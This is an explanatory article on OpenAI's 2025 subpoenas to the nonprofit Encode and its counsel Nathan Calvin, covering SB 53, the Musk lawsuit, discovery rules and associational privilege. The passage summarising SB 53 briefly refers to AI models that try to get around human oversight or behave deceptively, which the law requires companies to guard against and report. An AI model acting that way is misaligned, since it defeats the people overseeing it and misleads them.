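# Nathan Calvin's account of OpenAI's subpoena over California's SB 53

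## Encode, SB 53 and the Musk lawsuit

On 10 October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, said publicly that OpenAI had used Elon Musk's lawsuit against it to demand his private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill. Encode had backed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it eleven days earlier. Calvin called the demand an attempt to intimidate critics, while OpenAI described it as routine fact-finding about who was behind a group that had sided with Musk in court.

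The dispute involves two largely unrelated matters: SB 53 in the California legislature and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in federal court in Oakland. Encode was involved in both, and much of the disagreement is about which one prompted OpenAI's subpoena.

### Discovery, subpoenas and friends of the court

In an American lawsuit, each side gathers evidence from the other and from outsiders between the complaint and the trial, in a stage called discovery. To get evidence from a non-party (a person or organisation that is neither suing nor being sued), lawyers use a subpoena, a legal demand to hand over documents or to testify. A lawyer in the case can sign one without asking the judge first. The recipient may object, and if the two sides cannot settle the objection, a judge decides.

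Musk's lawyers used subpoenas too. According to the entry for the day Calvin went public in Law360's running log of the case, *Musk v. Altman et al*, a magistrate judge was letting Musk's side send a subpoena by Federal Express to a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, after process servers and investigators had tried 11 times to hand it to her in person. In February 2026, OpenAI was itself opposing a demand for private records in a separate copyright case. It urged a New York judge not to give authors and newspapers its president's personal journal, and called the demand a "severe invasion of privacy".

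Encode filed an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit, and OpenAI's explanation for the subpoena starts from that filing. An amicus brief (from *amicus curiae*, "friend of the court") is a written argument that a non-party voluntarily files to inform the court on a question in the case. In a federal trial court, the filer generally needs the judge's permission. The filer does not become a party and has no say in how either side runs the case.

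### Encode and its first California bill

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020 as a youth organisation concerned with AI. By the end of 2024 it had more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries, according to Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024). It worked on deepfakes, children's online safety and the oversight of algorithmic weapons, as well as on more distant risks. Despite its many volunteers, Encode was a small organisation, with three full-time staff in 2025.

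Calvin was one of them. In the press release announcing its brief, Encode (2024) gave his title as Vice President of State Affairs and General Counsel, so he both ran its work on state legislation and served as its chief lawyer. A demand for his messages about a state bill therefore covered much of his ordinary work correspondence.

Encode's first big fight in California was over SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made the largest AI companies take extra steps against catastrophic risks. Encode co-sponsored the bill; in California, a sponsor is usually an outside group, not a legislator, that helps shape a bill and pushes for it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and set up a working group to advise on what the state should do instead. Its recommendations guided the drafting of SB 53.

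### Musk's case and Encode's brief

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit and left its board in 2018. He first sued in a state court in February 2024, then brought a new case in federal court that August. The defendants included OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims*, Musk's central complaint was that Altman had manipulated him into supporting the nonprofit with promises about AI safety, then betrayed those promises by partnering with Microsoft and pushing to turn a profit. Reports of the trial put Musk's contributions at $38 million; earlier coverage had said $44 million or $45 million.

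By 2024 the OpenAI nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary that paid investors returns up to a cap. OpenAI now wanted to move control of its operations to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public good against shareholders' financial interests. In November 2024 Musk asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would hold things in place until trial. Among other things, he wanted it to block the restructuring.

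Encode supported only that part. According to the court docket, it filed on 27 December 2024, one day after OpenAI published its case for the new structure. Encode announced the filing on 29 December. Its argument was about the public interest, which a judge may consider in deciding on an injunction, and had little to do with Musk's own grievances. Encode argued that OpenAI, as a charity, was legally bound to put safety and the public first, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation would have to balance the public good against investors' money and would owe the public no enforceable duty. It said the change would also undercut two safeguards: OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and the nonprofit board's power to cancel all equity if safety required it. Encode also argued that control over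 human-level AI was a charitable asset that no sale price could replace. Its announcement included statements of support from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. This means little, since a would-be amicus normally asks every party for its position, and the side that the brief helps has good reason to consent.

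In the filing, Encode also told the court that no lawyer for any party had written any of the brief, and that nobody other than Encode or its counsel had contributed money intended to fund its preparation or submission. This is narrower than saying Musk had never given Encode anything, since it doesn't cover donations for salaries and rent, or conversations. But it was a formal statement to a federal judge on a question very close to the one OpenAI later said it was asking. OpenAI's lawyers, who are on the list of people to whom Encode sent the filing, had it about eight months before the subpoena.

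Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for an injunction on 4 March 2025 but offered to speed up the trial (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025), she considered it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. She found the founders' early emails highly suggestive, but not enough by themselves to show that he was likely to win.

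Two months later OpenAI changed its plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring in October 2025, the same month Calvin made his accusation. The nonprofit took a 26 percent stake in the new public benefit corporation, and Microsoft took 27 percent.

### SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, eleven days after Encode's court filing. It is lighter than its predecessor and works mostly through disclosure. Formally named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, it was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

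SB 53 places its strictest requirements on companies, including OpenAI, that have at least $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they test their models for catastrophic risk and what protections they apply, including against a model that tries to get around human oversight. They must follow this framework and, if they change it, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Smaller developers of frontier models only have to publish basic information about each new model, such as its intended uses and terms of service.

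Developers must also report certain safety incidents, including dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or sooner if someone is in imminent physical danger.

The law forbids retaliation against covered employees who go to state or federal authorities with reasonable cause to believe that their employer is putting public health and safety at substantial risk. Large companies must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising such concerns. The law does not limit what companies can build, but it prevents them from keeping their safety practices secret or abandoning them without saying so.

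Encode backed SB 53 throughout. When OpenAI's subpoena reached Encode and Calvin in August 2025, the bill was still before the legislature and could still be amended, so messages about strategy and possible amendments were still current. OpenAI had given Newsom its own views on AI regulation in a letter. The Senate passed the bill in a final vote of 29 to 8 on 13 September, and Newsom signed it into law on 29 September, before Calvin spoke publicly.

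### The counterclaims

Meanwhile, on 9 April 2025, OpenAI had filed counterclaims against Musk and his AI company xAI in the lawsuit he had brought. OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk had pledged $1 billion and paid far less. By its account, he agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm, but wanted to be its chief executive and hold a majority of the shares, and he told his wealth manager to register a public benefit corporation for it. When the other founders refused his terms, he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and he left when they refused that too.

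Years later, according to OpenAI, Musk could not bear ChatGPT's success and "made it his project to take down OpenAI". OpenAI alleged that he attacked it in the press, in posts to his more than 200 million followers, and through harassing lawsuits and a pretextual demand for corporate records. Most recently, he had offered $97.4 billion in what OpenAI called a "sham bid", which it said was designed to disrupt its future. OpenAI asked the court to order Musk to stop and to hold him responsible for the damage.

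OpenAI described a campaign by Musk to stop the restructuring by many means while "pretending to represent the public." Someone who believed that would naturally wonder about a public-interest group like Encode, which had asked for the same order in the same case, so OpenAI's lawyers might have been curious about its funding. The theory gives them much less reason to be curious about SB 53, a bill on safety disclosures that came after Encode's brief and would also bind xAI if it met the same thresholds.

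Musk asked the court to dismiss or postpone the counterclaims. On 12 August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found OpenAI's allegations legally sufficient and let them proceed, according to *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (Sophia, 2025). Law360 reported on 29 August that a magistrate judge had blocked OpenAI, for the time being, from further discovery into the $97.4 billion offer, which was part of the alleged harassment campaign, and into any part that Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had played in the offer.

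### The verdict and what is left of the case

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk had dropped his fraud claims just before it, leaving two of his 26 claims for the jury (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that he had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

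The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, the issue on which Encode had sided with Musk. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk complained he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No report of a filing has followed.

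The jury never heard Musk's antitrust claims, which the judge had put on hold indefinitely in April 2025, as Atkins (2025) reported in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*. On 1 July 2026 she appointed a senior federal judge from Alabama to mediate those claims and everything else still unresolved, and the order expressly covers counterclaims, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

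OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending that summer, and the May verdict had not resolved its allegation of a harassment campaign. Musk filed his answer to the counterclaims in August 2026, sixteen months after OpenAI had brought them. According to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026), he responded to 127 separate allegations and, among other things, denied having been "incensed" when he left the board. He also accused OpenAI of inequitable conduct.

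## What Calvin said and how OpenAI answered

OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August 2025, one on Encode and one on Calvin, as Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. The first went to Encode's corporate address. A sheriff's deputy brought the second to Calvin's home on a Tuesday evening, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin had graduated from Stanford Law School three years earlier and had joined Encode the year before.

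When the public learned of the subpoenas in September, they seemed to concern only Musk and Meta. In October, Calvin revealed that OpenAI had also demanded his messages about SB 53, and he bases his accusation on that demand.

### The September report

Emily Shugerman broke the story in the San Francisco Standard. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quoted in *OpenAI #15*, she reported that OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, and any communications between Encode, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into his bid for OpenAI. Calvin told Shugerman that the demand was easy to answer because no such documents existed. At least two other AI safety nonprofits had received similar papers, according to Al-Sibai's summary of the report, *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*.

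Other outlets described the demands the same way. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, for instance, said OpenAI wanted documents related to Musk and Meta. Even thezvi, a harsh critic of OpenAI, assumed at the time that the company had demanded nothing else. Thezvi later wrote that one could have some sympathy for a company that really believed in such a plot and asked only about that.

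Calvin sounded fairly charitable in September. He told the Standard that OpenAI's people were in a "paranoid bubble". Meta was poaching their staff and Musk really was out to get them, he said, but they had begun to see enemies where there were none, and they had trouble believing that Encode's staff simply cared about the issue. But he also said that lawyers and reporters were taking up a lot of his time, and that if OpenAI's goal was to make Encode's work harder, it had had some success. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said that Encode respected OpenAI and wanted its mission to succeed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

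This account mostly describes an honest mistake, since a company that sincerely but wrongly suspected Musk of running a front group would have an ordinary reason to ask about him. By October Calvin was calling the lawsuit a pretext, a much more serious charge. He had had the subpoena since August, so its contents were not new to him. But the bill had since become law, and he felt free to talk about the part of the subpoena that concerned the bill.

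### The October thread

Calvin posted his thread on X on 10 October. He wrote that OpenAI had asked for all his private communications about SB 53, including his texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode began as a youth organisation and Revanur was still at college, which helps explain the contact with students. The messages with former employees are more sensitive, because SB 53 protects AI company staff who report dangers, and people who had left OpenAI might well have talked to the bill's backers on the understanding that OpenAI would never read what they wrote.

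His argument, put in order, runs like this:

1. Musk has nothing to do with Encode. He does not fund it, he was not behind SB 53, and Encode has never spoken to him.
2. OpenAI was still free to ask, and it did, in the subpoena to Encode's corporate address about funders and contacts with Musk. "If OpenAI had stopped there, maybe you could argue it was in good faith."
3. OpenAI did not stop there. It sent a deputy to Calvin's home with a demand for his private messages, including those about a bill that would regulate OpenAI, while legislators were still debating that bill.
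4. Musk's lawsuit had no bearing on the bill, so OpenAI had no legal right to those messages.
5. The lawsuit was therefore a pretext. OpenAI was using it to intimidate critics and to imply that Musk was behind all of them.

In the second step, Calvin conceded that a group that files a brief in a lawsuit may have to answer some questions about its funding, and that OpenAI may have sincerely suspected Musk. His argument rests mainly on the third step, where the subpoena's timing matters as much as its breadth. The bill could still be amended, and Calvin wondered what OpenAI might gain from learning how Encode had lobbied and whom it had talked to, according to Field (2025), who interviewed him for *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

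As further evidence, he cited a magistrate judge's criticism of OpenAI's conduct in discovery more broadly, and a letter from OpenAI to Newsom that, in Calvin's view, would have gutted the bill.

In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), Calvin said he held back until Newsom had signed SB 53 because he did not want the bill to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting while its supporters were still trying to get it passed. He was then prompted to speak by a LinkedIn post from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, which said that OpenAI "worked to improve" SB 53 and that the final version offered a clearer path to bringing California's standards into line with federal ones. Calvin wrote that he had literally laughed out loud, and he told Goldman that Lehane's description was deeply at odds with his experience of the previous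 few months.

Calvin then turned to Lehane's career. He listed Boeing, the Weinstein Company and Goldman Sachs among Lehane's former public relations clients, and repeated what someone who had worked on a campaign with Lehane told the New Yorker, that the campaign's goal had been intimidation. This is the weakest part of the thread, because it describes Lehane's reputation but gives no evidence connecting him with the subpoenas.

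Calvin also praised OpenAI in the thread. He wrote that he got value from using its products, that its safety research was "worthy of genuine praise", and that many of its employees cared a lot about doing good in the world. He also called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. OpenAI was the most highly valued private company in the world, and Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told Goldman that having such a company come after you was terrifying. Lawyers represented Encode for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

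Calvin closed by asking whether anyone believed OpenAI's actions fit its nonprofit mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. Encode had based its court brief on the same mission. Calvin added that OpenAI still had time to do better and that he hoped it would.

### OpenAI's case

In September, before Calvin posted anything, OpenAI attorney Ann O'Leary explained the company's position to the Standard. O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Newsom, said OpenAI wanted to know who had funded the groups opposing it and whether those funders held direct equity stakes, potentially worth billions of dollars, in its competitors. She said the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" on the question.

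O'Leary also suspected people other than Musk. According to Al-Sibai, the possible funders included Zuckerberg and two investors in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. On an earlier call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, an OpenAI representative suggested that OpenAI's competitors were funding them and asked them to "reveal themselves", according to Gizmodo.

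The worry behind this is reasonable. Judges and legislators listen to a group like Encode partly because it claims to speak for the public. They would want to know if an investor in a rival company were paying for its work, and so would the company the group opposed.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to Calvin on X the same day that there was "quite a lot more to the story". He said OpenAI was defending itself in the lawsuit against Musk, who he believed was trying to damage the company for his own financial benefit. Encode, he said, had quickly become one of the first outside groups to file in Musk's support and had not fully disclosed its funding. Kwon found it strange that an AI safety organisation would side with Musk at all. He said OpenAI had wanted to know, and still did, whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI.

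Kwon had a fair point about the funding, since Encode's assurance to the court covered only the money for its brief. Lapowsky reported in *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* that Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk and has itself received money from Musk in the past. (The institute has also funded the publisher of Transformer, which ran her article.) A past donation to one of Encode's donors does not make Musk a funder of Encode, and Kwon did not mention the link in his posts. But OpenAI's lawyers evidently had it in mind, because they named the institute in the subpoena alongside Musk and Meta. The link makes the question about Musk's funding look less far-fetched than Calvin's flat denial suggests.

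Kwon called the subpoena a routine step in litigation. He wrote that an outside group that gets involved in a lawsuit should expect the normal legal process, and that Encode's lawyers had presumably told it so. He described a subpoena as a way to gather facts rather than an accusation, and said this one was not a separate legal action against Encode or Calvin. If they had no relevant information, he wrote, they could say so.

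He also wrote that OpenAI had been asking for some time who was funding Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53, because Encode had publicly linked itself to both. This is his best answer to Calvin's fourth step. If a competitor was secretly paying Encode to oppose the restructuring, it might also have been funding Encode's lobbying in Sacramento, which would connect the bill to the lawsuit.

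To back this up, Kwon published the subpoena's nine requests and invited people to judge what it was about. Many focused on the request for all documents about SB 53, including any that showed Musk's involvement. In a second post, Kwon replied that "all" is standard language, and that lawyers for the two sides then object, negotiate and narrow down what the recipient will hand over. He wrote that critics were fixing on one word and ignoring the hundreds of others that made OpenAI's real concern clear. Lawyers do have a reason to start with a request as broad as the one on SB 53 and negotiate from there, since they cannot know in advance what a recipient holds, and a narrow request makes it easy to leave out the one document that matters.

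Finally, Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had offered comments on harmonising the bill with other standards. He pointed out that OpenAI had been among the first companies to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models, and that it still let American and British government institutes test its systems. He added that it had told its staff they could disagree with the company about regulation, as some had over SB 1047. He and Calvin seem to have been describing much the same lobbying, but Calvin thought that what Kwon called harmonisation would have exempted OpenAI from the law's main duties.

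Calvin responded to Kwon's first post by reposting other people's rebuttals rather than writing his own, as thezvi recorded. In one, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who is not an ally of the safety groups, wrote that the requests Kwon had published did not support Kwon's claims. In another, Michael Cohen referred Kwon to the distinction Calvin had drawn in the thread between asking Encode about Musk and asking for everything else.

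### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI has stood by Kwon's account. When Lapowsky asked about the subpoenas in early 2026, the company told her its legal team, not Lehane, was in charge of discovery, and referred her to Kwon's thread. By then O'Leary had joined OpenAI as vice president of global policy.

In June 2026 OpenAI raised the subject of hidden backers again in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), without mentioning Encode or the subpoenas. OpenAI wrote that groups that campaign on AI should "be honest about whom they represent" and avoid astroturfing, which means passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots one.

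Lehane gave a fuller version of the harmonisation argument in remarks that Encode (2026) posted on its website. He said that states such as California were going to regulate AI regardless, and that the only open question was how. According to him, OpenAI saw a chance to get the states to copy one another and so reach the common standards it had originally wanted from the federal government. That is a coherent reason to try to change SB 53 without trying to defeat it, but it does not explain why OpenAI would need Encode's messages about the bill.

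### The deputy and the unanswered objection

Calvin and Kwon disagree about how the subpoena reached Calvin's home. Calvin said the visit came without warning during dinner. He told Field he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night. Kwon wrote that he had checked with OpenAI's outside law firm, that the firm had used its standard vendor, and that deputies quite commonly work part-time delivering legal papers. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* presents this as a claim that service by sheriff is standard procedure. Kwon's point was narrower. He meant that the man was probably doing a side job and that OpenAI had not chosen him because he was a deputy. Kwon added that OpenAI had been "informed that they called Calvin ahead of time" to arrange the delivery, so it should not have surprised him.

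Calvin probably did receive phone calls before the deputy came. According to Al-Sibai, Calvin told the Standard in September, weeks before Kwon raised the matter, that he had been getting strange calls for several days before the visit. It is unclear whether the callers explained what they wanted and agreed a time with him. Kwon's version came from the vendor through the law firm, and Calvin does not appear to have answered it publicly. Both men could be telling the truth if the callers were vague or Calvin did not take them seriously.

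They also differ over what happened next. Calvin wrote that Encode had sent OpenAI a formal objection explaining why it would not hand over private communications, and that OpenAI never replied. "They have not said anything since," he told Goldman. Kwon, however, wrote that the two sides' lawyers had "interacted" and that the exchanges had by all accounts been civil and professional. He said Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond on the rest, and that discovery was now closed.

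Calvin's and Kwon's accounts agree on what Encode's side did. But Kwon never wrote that OpenAI had answered the objection, and his word "interacted" could cover anything from a call about deadlines to real bargaining over the requests. Neither side seems to have published the letters, which would be worth seeing because Kwon's defence of the phrase "all documents" depends on lawyers narrowing it afterwards. If Calvin is right, OpenAI let the objection go unanswered, did not try to narrow the requests, and gave up on the SB 53 messages once Encode refused. Giving up on them would be a little surprising, whichever side is right about why OpenAI wanted them.

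## What the subpoena asked for and whether the law allowed it

Kwon published the nine requests to show that the subpoena was about Musk, and most of them are. Five concern only Musk or other named outsiders, and a sixth concerns bids to buy OpenAI. The other three have no such limit, and one of those is the request about SB 53. The list, as thezvi transcribed it, comes to this:

| No. | What OpenAI asked for | Limited to |
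|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything on any part Musk played in founding Encode | Musk |
| 2 | Everything on outsiders' involvement in Encode's advocacy, lobbying or public statements about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg, the Future of Life Institute |
| 3 | All communications with those outsiders about OpenAI or the lawsuit, and anything referring to them | Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg, the Future of Life Institute |
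| 4 | Everything on gifts, grants, loans or investments, direct or indirect, made or merely contemplated | Musk |
| 5 | Documents sufficient to show every Encode funder, with amounts and dates | No limit |
| 6 | Everything on OpenAI's governance or structure, and any possible change to it | No limit |
| 7 | Everything on SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, including any involvement by Musk | No limit |
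| 8 | Everything on any part Musk played in an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring | Musk |
| 9 | Everything on Musk's February 2025 offer, or any other bid for OpenAI or its assets | Bids for OpenAI |

"Musk" here includes his companies and people acting for him. Four of the requests name two such people: Jared Birchall, who manages his money, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who works for Musk's company Neuralink.

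Of the three open-ended requests, number 5 would have been the easiest to answer, because a list of donors would do. Numbers 6 and 7 would have meant searching everyone's email and texts. Calvin's thread is about SB 53, which number 7 covered, but number 6 was about as broad, since it covered OpenAI's structure, the subject of Encode's other big campaign.

### Rewriting request 7

Request 7 covers everything about the bill, so it includes what Calvin had written about it to the legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees he listed in his thread, though it does not name them. He was right about what he would have had to hand over, but a reader of his thread could easily and wrongly think that OpenAI had singled out those correspondents.

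One way to test Kwon's reply that critics were over-reading the word "all" is to rewrite the request so that it asks only about Musk:

> All documents and communications concerning any involvement by Musk, or anyone acting for him, in Encode's work on SB 53.

This version still starts with "all", but nobody would have much reason to object to it. If Calvin is telling the truth about Musk, Encode could have answered it in one word. The request OpenAI actually sent opens by asking about the bill and mentions Musk only as an example of what to include, so Encode would have had to hand over its drafts, its vote counts and whatever former employees had told it, whether or not Musk came up. Linch Zhang, one of the critics whose replies Calvin reposted, made the same point by putting "anything" and "including" in capitals.

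OpenAI's lawyers could have written a narrower request, as they did in request 8, which asked only about Musk's part in the open letter. Request 2 had also covered most of the Musk question, since it included his involvement in any Encode lobbying that concerned OpenAI. Request 7 therefore added little about Musk and mainly extended the subpoena to Encode's own work on the bill.

Kwon also wrote that if Encode had no relevant information, it could say so. That answer works for the requests about Musk but not for requests 5, 6 and 7, because Encode obviously had funders, opinions about OpenAI's structure and many messages about SB 53.

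### Relevance and proportionality

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the limits of discovery. A party may obtain unprivileged material that is relevant to any party's claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Relevance is a low bar, and a document can be relevant without proving anything by itself. To judge proportionality, a court weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. The court must also limit discovery that a party could get more easily elsewhere.

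Musk's own claims were about what OpenAI's founders had promised him, and Encode's funding has no bearing on that. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how it would matter to the lawsuit if Musk had funded nonprofits to attack OpenAI. Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee, harshly criticizes the subpoenas but disagrees with Grimmelmann on this point. According to thezvi, Page argued that OpenAI's counterclaims entitle it to seek evidence of Musk's alleged harassment from outsiders, as long as its requests are well founded and narrowly tailored.

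Page seems to be right, because secretly paying a public-interest group to go after OpenAI would fit the campaign OpenAI had alleged. But the evidence was not urgent, because Judge Gonzalez Rogers had split the case in two. According to *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk*, OpenAI's harassment theory had to wait until the first phase, on Musk's claims, was over.

OpenAI had only an amicus brief and a past donation from Musk to one of Encode's donors to support its suspicion. In a lawsuit over layoffs at Twitter, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware noted that some requests to people who weren't parties to the case looked relevant on their face, because the recipients had worked at Twitter at the time and had advised Musk on the layoffs. Encode had no comparable role in the events Musk and OpenAI were suing each other over.

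Request 4, about money from Musk, probably passes anyway because it is specific and easy to answer. Thezvi, who is not a lawyer and went through the list with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5, found no fault with this request. OpenAI could have asked Musk instead, since he was already a party to the case, but he was not a very good source. *Musk texts face close US court scrutiny after OpenAI cites 'paltry' production* (Swift, 2025) reported that in September a judge found he had been unreasonably slow to produce his texts with Zilis and Birchall, and ordered the three to search all their messages to one another.

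Request 5, for every funder, is harder to defend. O'Leary's question about backers with stakes in competitors may be fair in politics, but OpenAI's counterclaims were against Musk and xAI, not investors in Anthropic. The best argument for the request is that Musk could have funded Encode through someone else without its knowledge, and only a full donor list would reveal it. That would justify asking about a few likely intermediaries, but it only weakly supports asking about everyone who ever gave Encode money.

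Request 7 is the hardest to justify. Kwon's theory is that a competitor might be paying for Encode's work on both the lawsuit and the bill. If so, the payments would be relevant, but Encode's emails about whistleblower clauses still would not be. Calvin was also Encode's general counsel, so some of his messages would have been legally privileged, and his lawyers would have had to review them and describe any they withheld.

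### The rules for non-parties

Rule 45 governs subpoenas to outsiders. It works in steps:

1. The lawyer who issues the subpoena must take reasonable steps to avoid putting undue burden or expense on the recipient. A judge can penalise a lawyer who doesn't, for instance by making the lawyer or client pay the recipient's legal fees.
2. The recipient of a demand for documents can object in writing, normally within 14 days.
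3. After an objection, the recipient need not hand over the disputed documents unless a judge orders it. The side that wants them has to ask for that order, in what lawyers call a motion to compel.
4. A judge who grants the order must protect the non-party from significant expense. The recipient can also go to court first, and the judge must then quash or modify a subpoena that imposes an undue burden or demands privileged material.

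Calvin therefore overstated his case when he wrote that OpenAI had "no legal right to ask for this information". OpenAI's lawyers could ask without a judge's permission, subject to the duty described in the first step. It was up to a judge to decide whether OpenAI had a right to get the information, and no judge did.

Receiving a subpoena carries no penalty, but a court can hold someone who ignores one in contempt, so Kwon overstated the opposite case when he wrote that subpoenas don't "carry penalties". Even a group that plans to refuse every request therefore needs a lawyer to refuse properly. Grimmelmann told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

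Under this rule, request 4 imposes almost no burden, and request 5 not much more. The objection to the full donor list is mainly about privacy. Request 7 would have been a serious burden for an organisation as small as Encode in the last weeks of the fight over the bill.

### Associational privilege

Encode also had a constitutional argument. The First Amendment protects people's freedom to join together for a cause, and courts have held that forcing a group to reveal its members, donors or internal discussions can scare people away from it. This protection, called associational privilege, can apply even when a private company wants the information, because forcing disclosure takes a court order and courts are part of the government.

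The privilege goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama was trying to drive the civil rights organisation out of the state, and a state court fined it $100,000 for refusing to hand over its membership lists. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the NAACP. Members whose names had become public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence, and the Court thought further disclosure would probably make people leave or keep them from joining.

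*Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) is closer to Encode's situation. Couples challenging Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, wanted the internal messages of the campaign that had promoted it. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court in Oakland, refused the request and set out a test. The group resisting disclosure must first show that it would plausibly lead to harassment, loss of members or some other chilling effect. The side seeking the material must then show that it is highly relevant (a stricter standard than Rule 26's), that the request is carefully tailored, and that the information is not available elsewhere. Unlike the campaign's organisers, Encode was not a party to the case in which it was subpoenaed, which if anything helps it.

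In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state attorney general the names of their major donors. The state had a real interest in catching fraud, but the Court found that collecting every charity's list was far out of proportion to that interest. The case concerned a standing rule for tens of thousands of charities, so it applies to a single subpoena only by analogy.

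A court would probably allow Request 4, because Musk was OpenAI's opponent in the case and a request limited to his money is about as narrow as such a request can be. The NAACP and Bonta rulings make demands like Request 5 harder to enforce. Encode would still have had to show, perhaps with sworn statements, that its donors had something to fear from OpenAI, which is less obvious than it was for the NAACP's members in Alabama in the 1950s.

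The privilege may cover only part of request 7. The *Perry* ruling protects private discussions of strategy among a campaign's core group, and Encode's internal messages about how to pass SB 53 fit that description well. But the court expressly limited its holding to such internal communications, so the messages Calvin emphasised, to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, might well fall outside it. Encode's better arguments for withholding those were the ordinary ones about relevance and burden.

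### Whether subpoenaing an amicus is routine

Kwon said that subpoenaing a third party that had inserted itself into the case was "a routine step in litigation." Page replied that Encode had only filed a brief on one question of public interest. He wrote that nonprofits do this all the time and that it is "HIGHLY unusual to subpoena them." He noted that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had also filed an amicus brief in the case, and added sarcastically that he expected OpenAI to subpoena her too. Law360's list of filings on the injunction includes both briefs.

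Page acknowledged that he was not neutral, since he had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on an open letter against the restructuring. He also overstated how much OpenAI could have learned about who was funding Encode's effort just by reading Encode's brief. The funding statement in the brief covered money for the brief itself, not Encode's general income. The comparison with Jennings is also a bit unfair, because there is no question about who pays a state attorney general.

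The journalist Timothy Lee wrote that he had covered cases like this for 20 years and had "never heard of a company behaving like this". He called the tactics scorched-earth, a description that the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought extremely hyperbolic. Thezvi thought that sending subpoenas is routine, but not one this broad over an amicus brief. Grimmelmann thought the approach might suit a fight between two giant companies, but called it "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits.

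It is hard to find a lawyer with no stake in the matter who defends the subpoena. The lawyers who have defended it publicly are O'Leary and Kwon, a former general counsel of OpenAI. The shortage of defenders is weak evidence against the subpoena, since litigators rarely go online to defend another firm's discovery requests. Still, Kwon gave no example of another company subpoenaing an amicus about its lobbying, and an example would have helped his case.

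### The August 2025 discovery order

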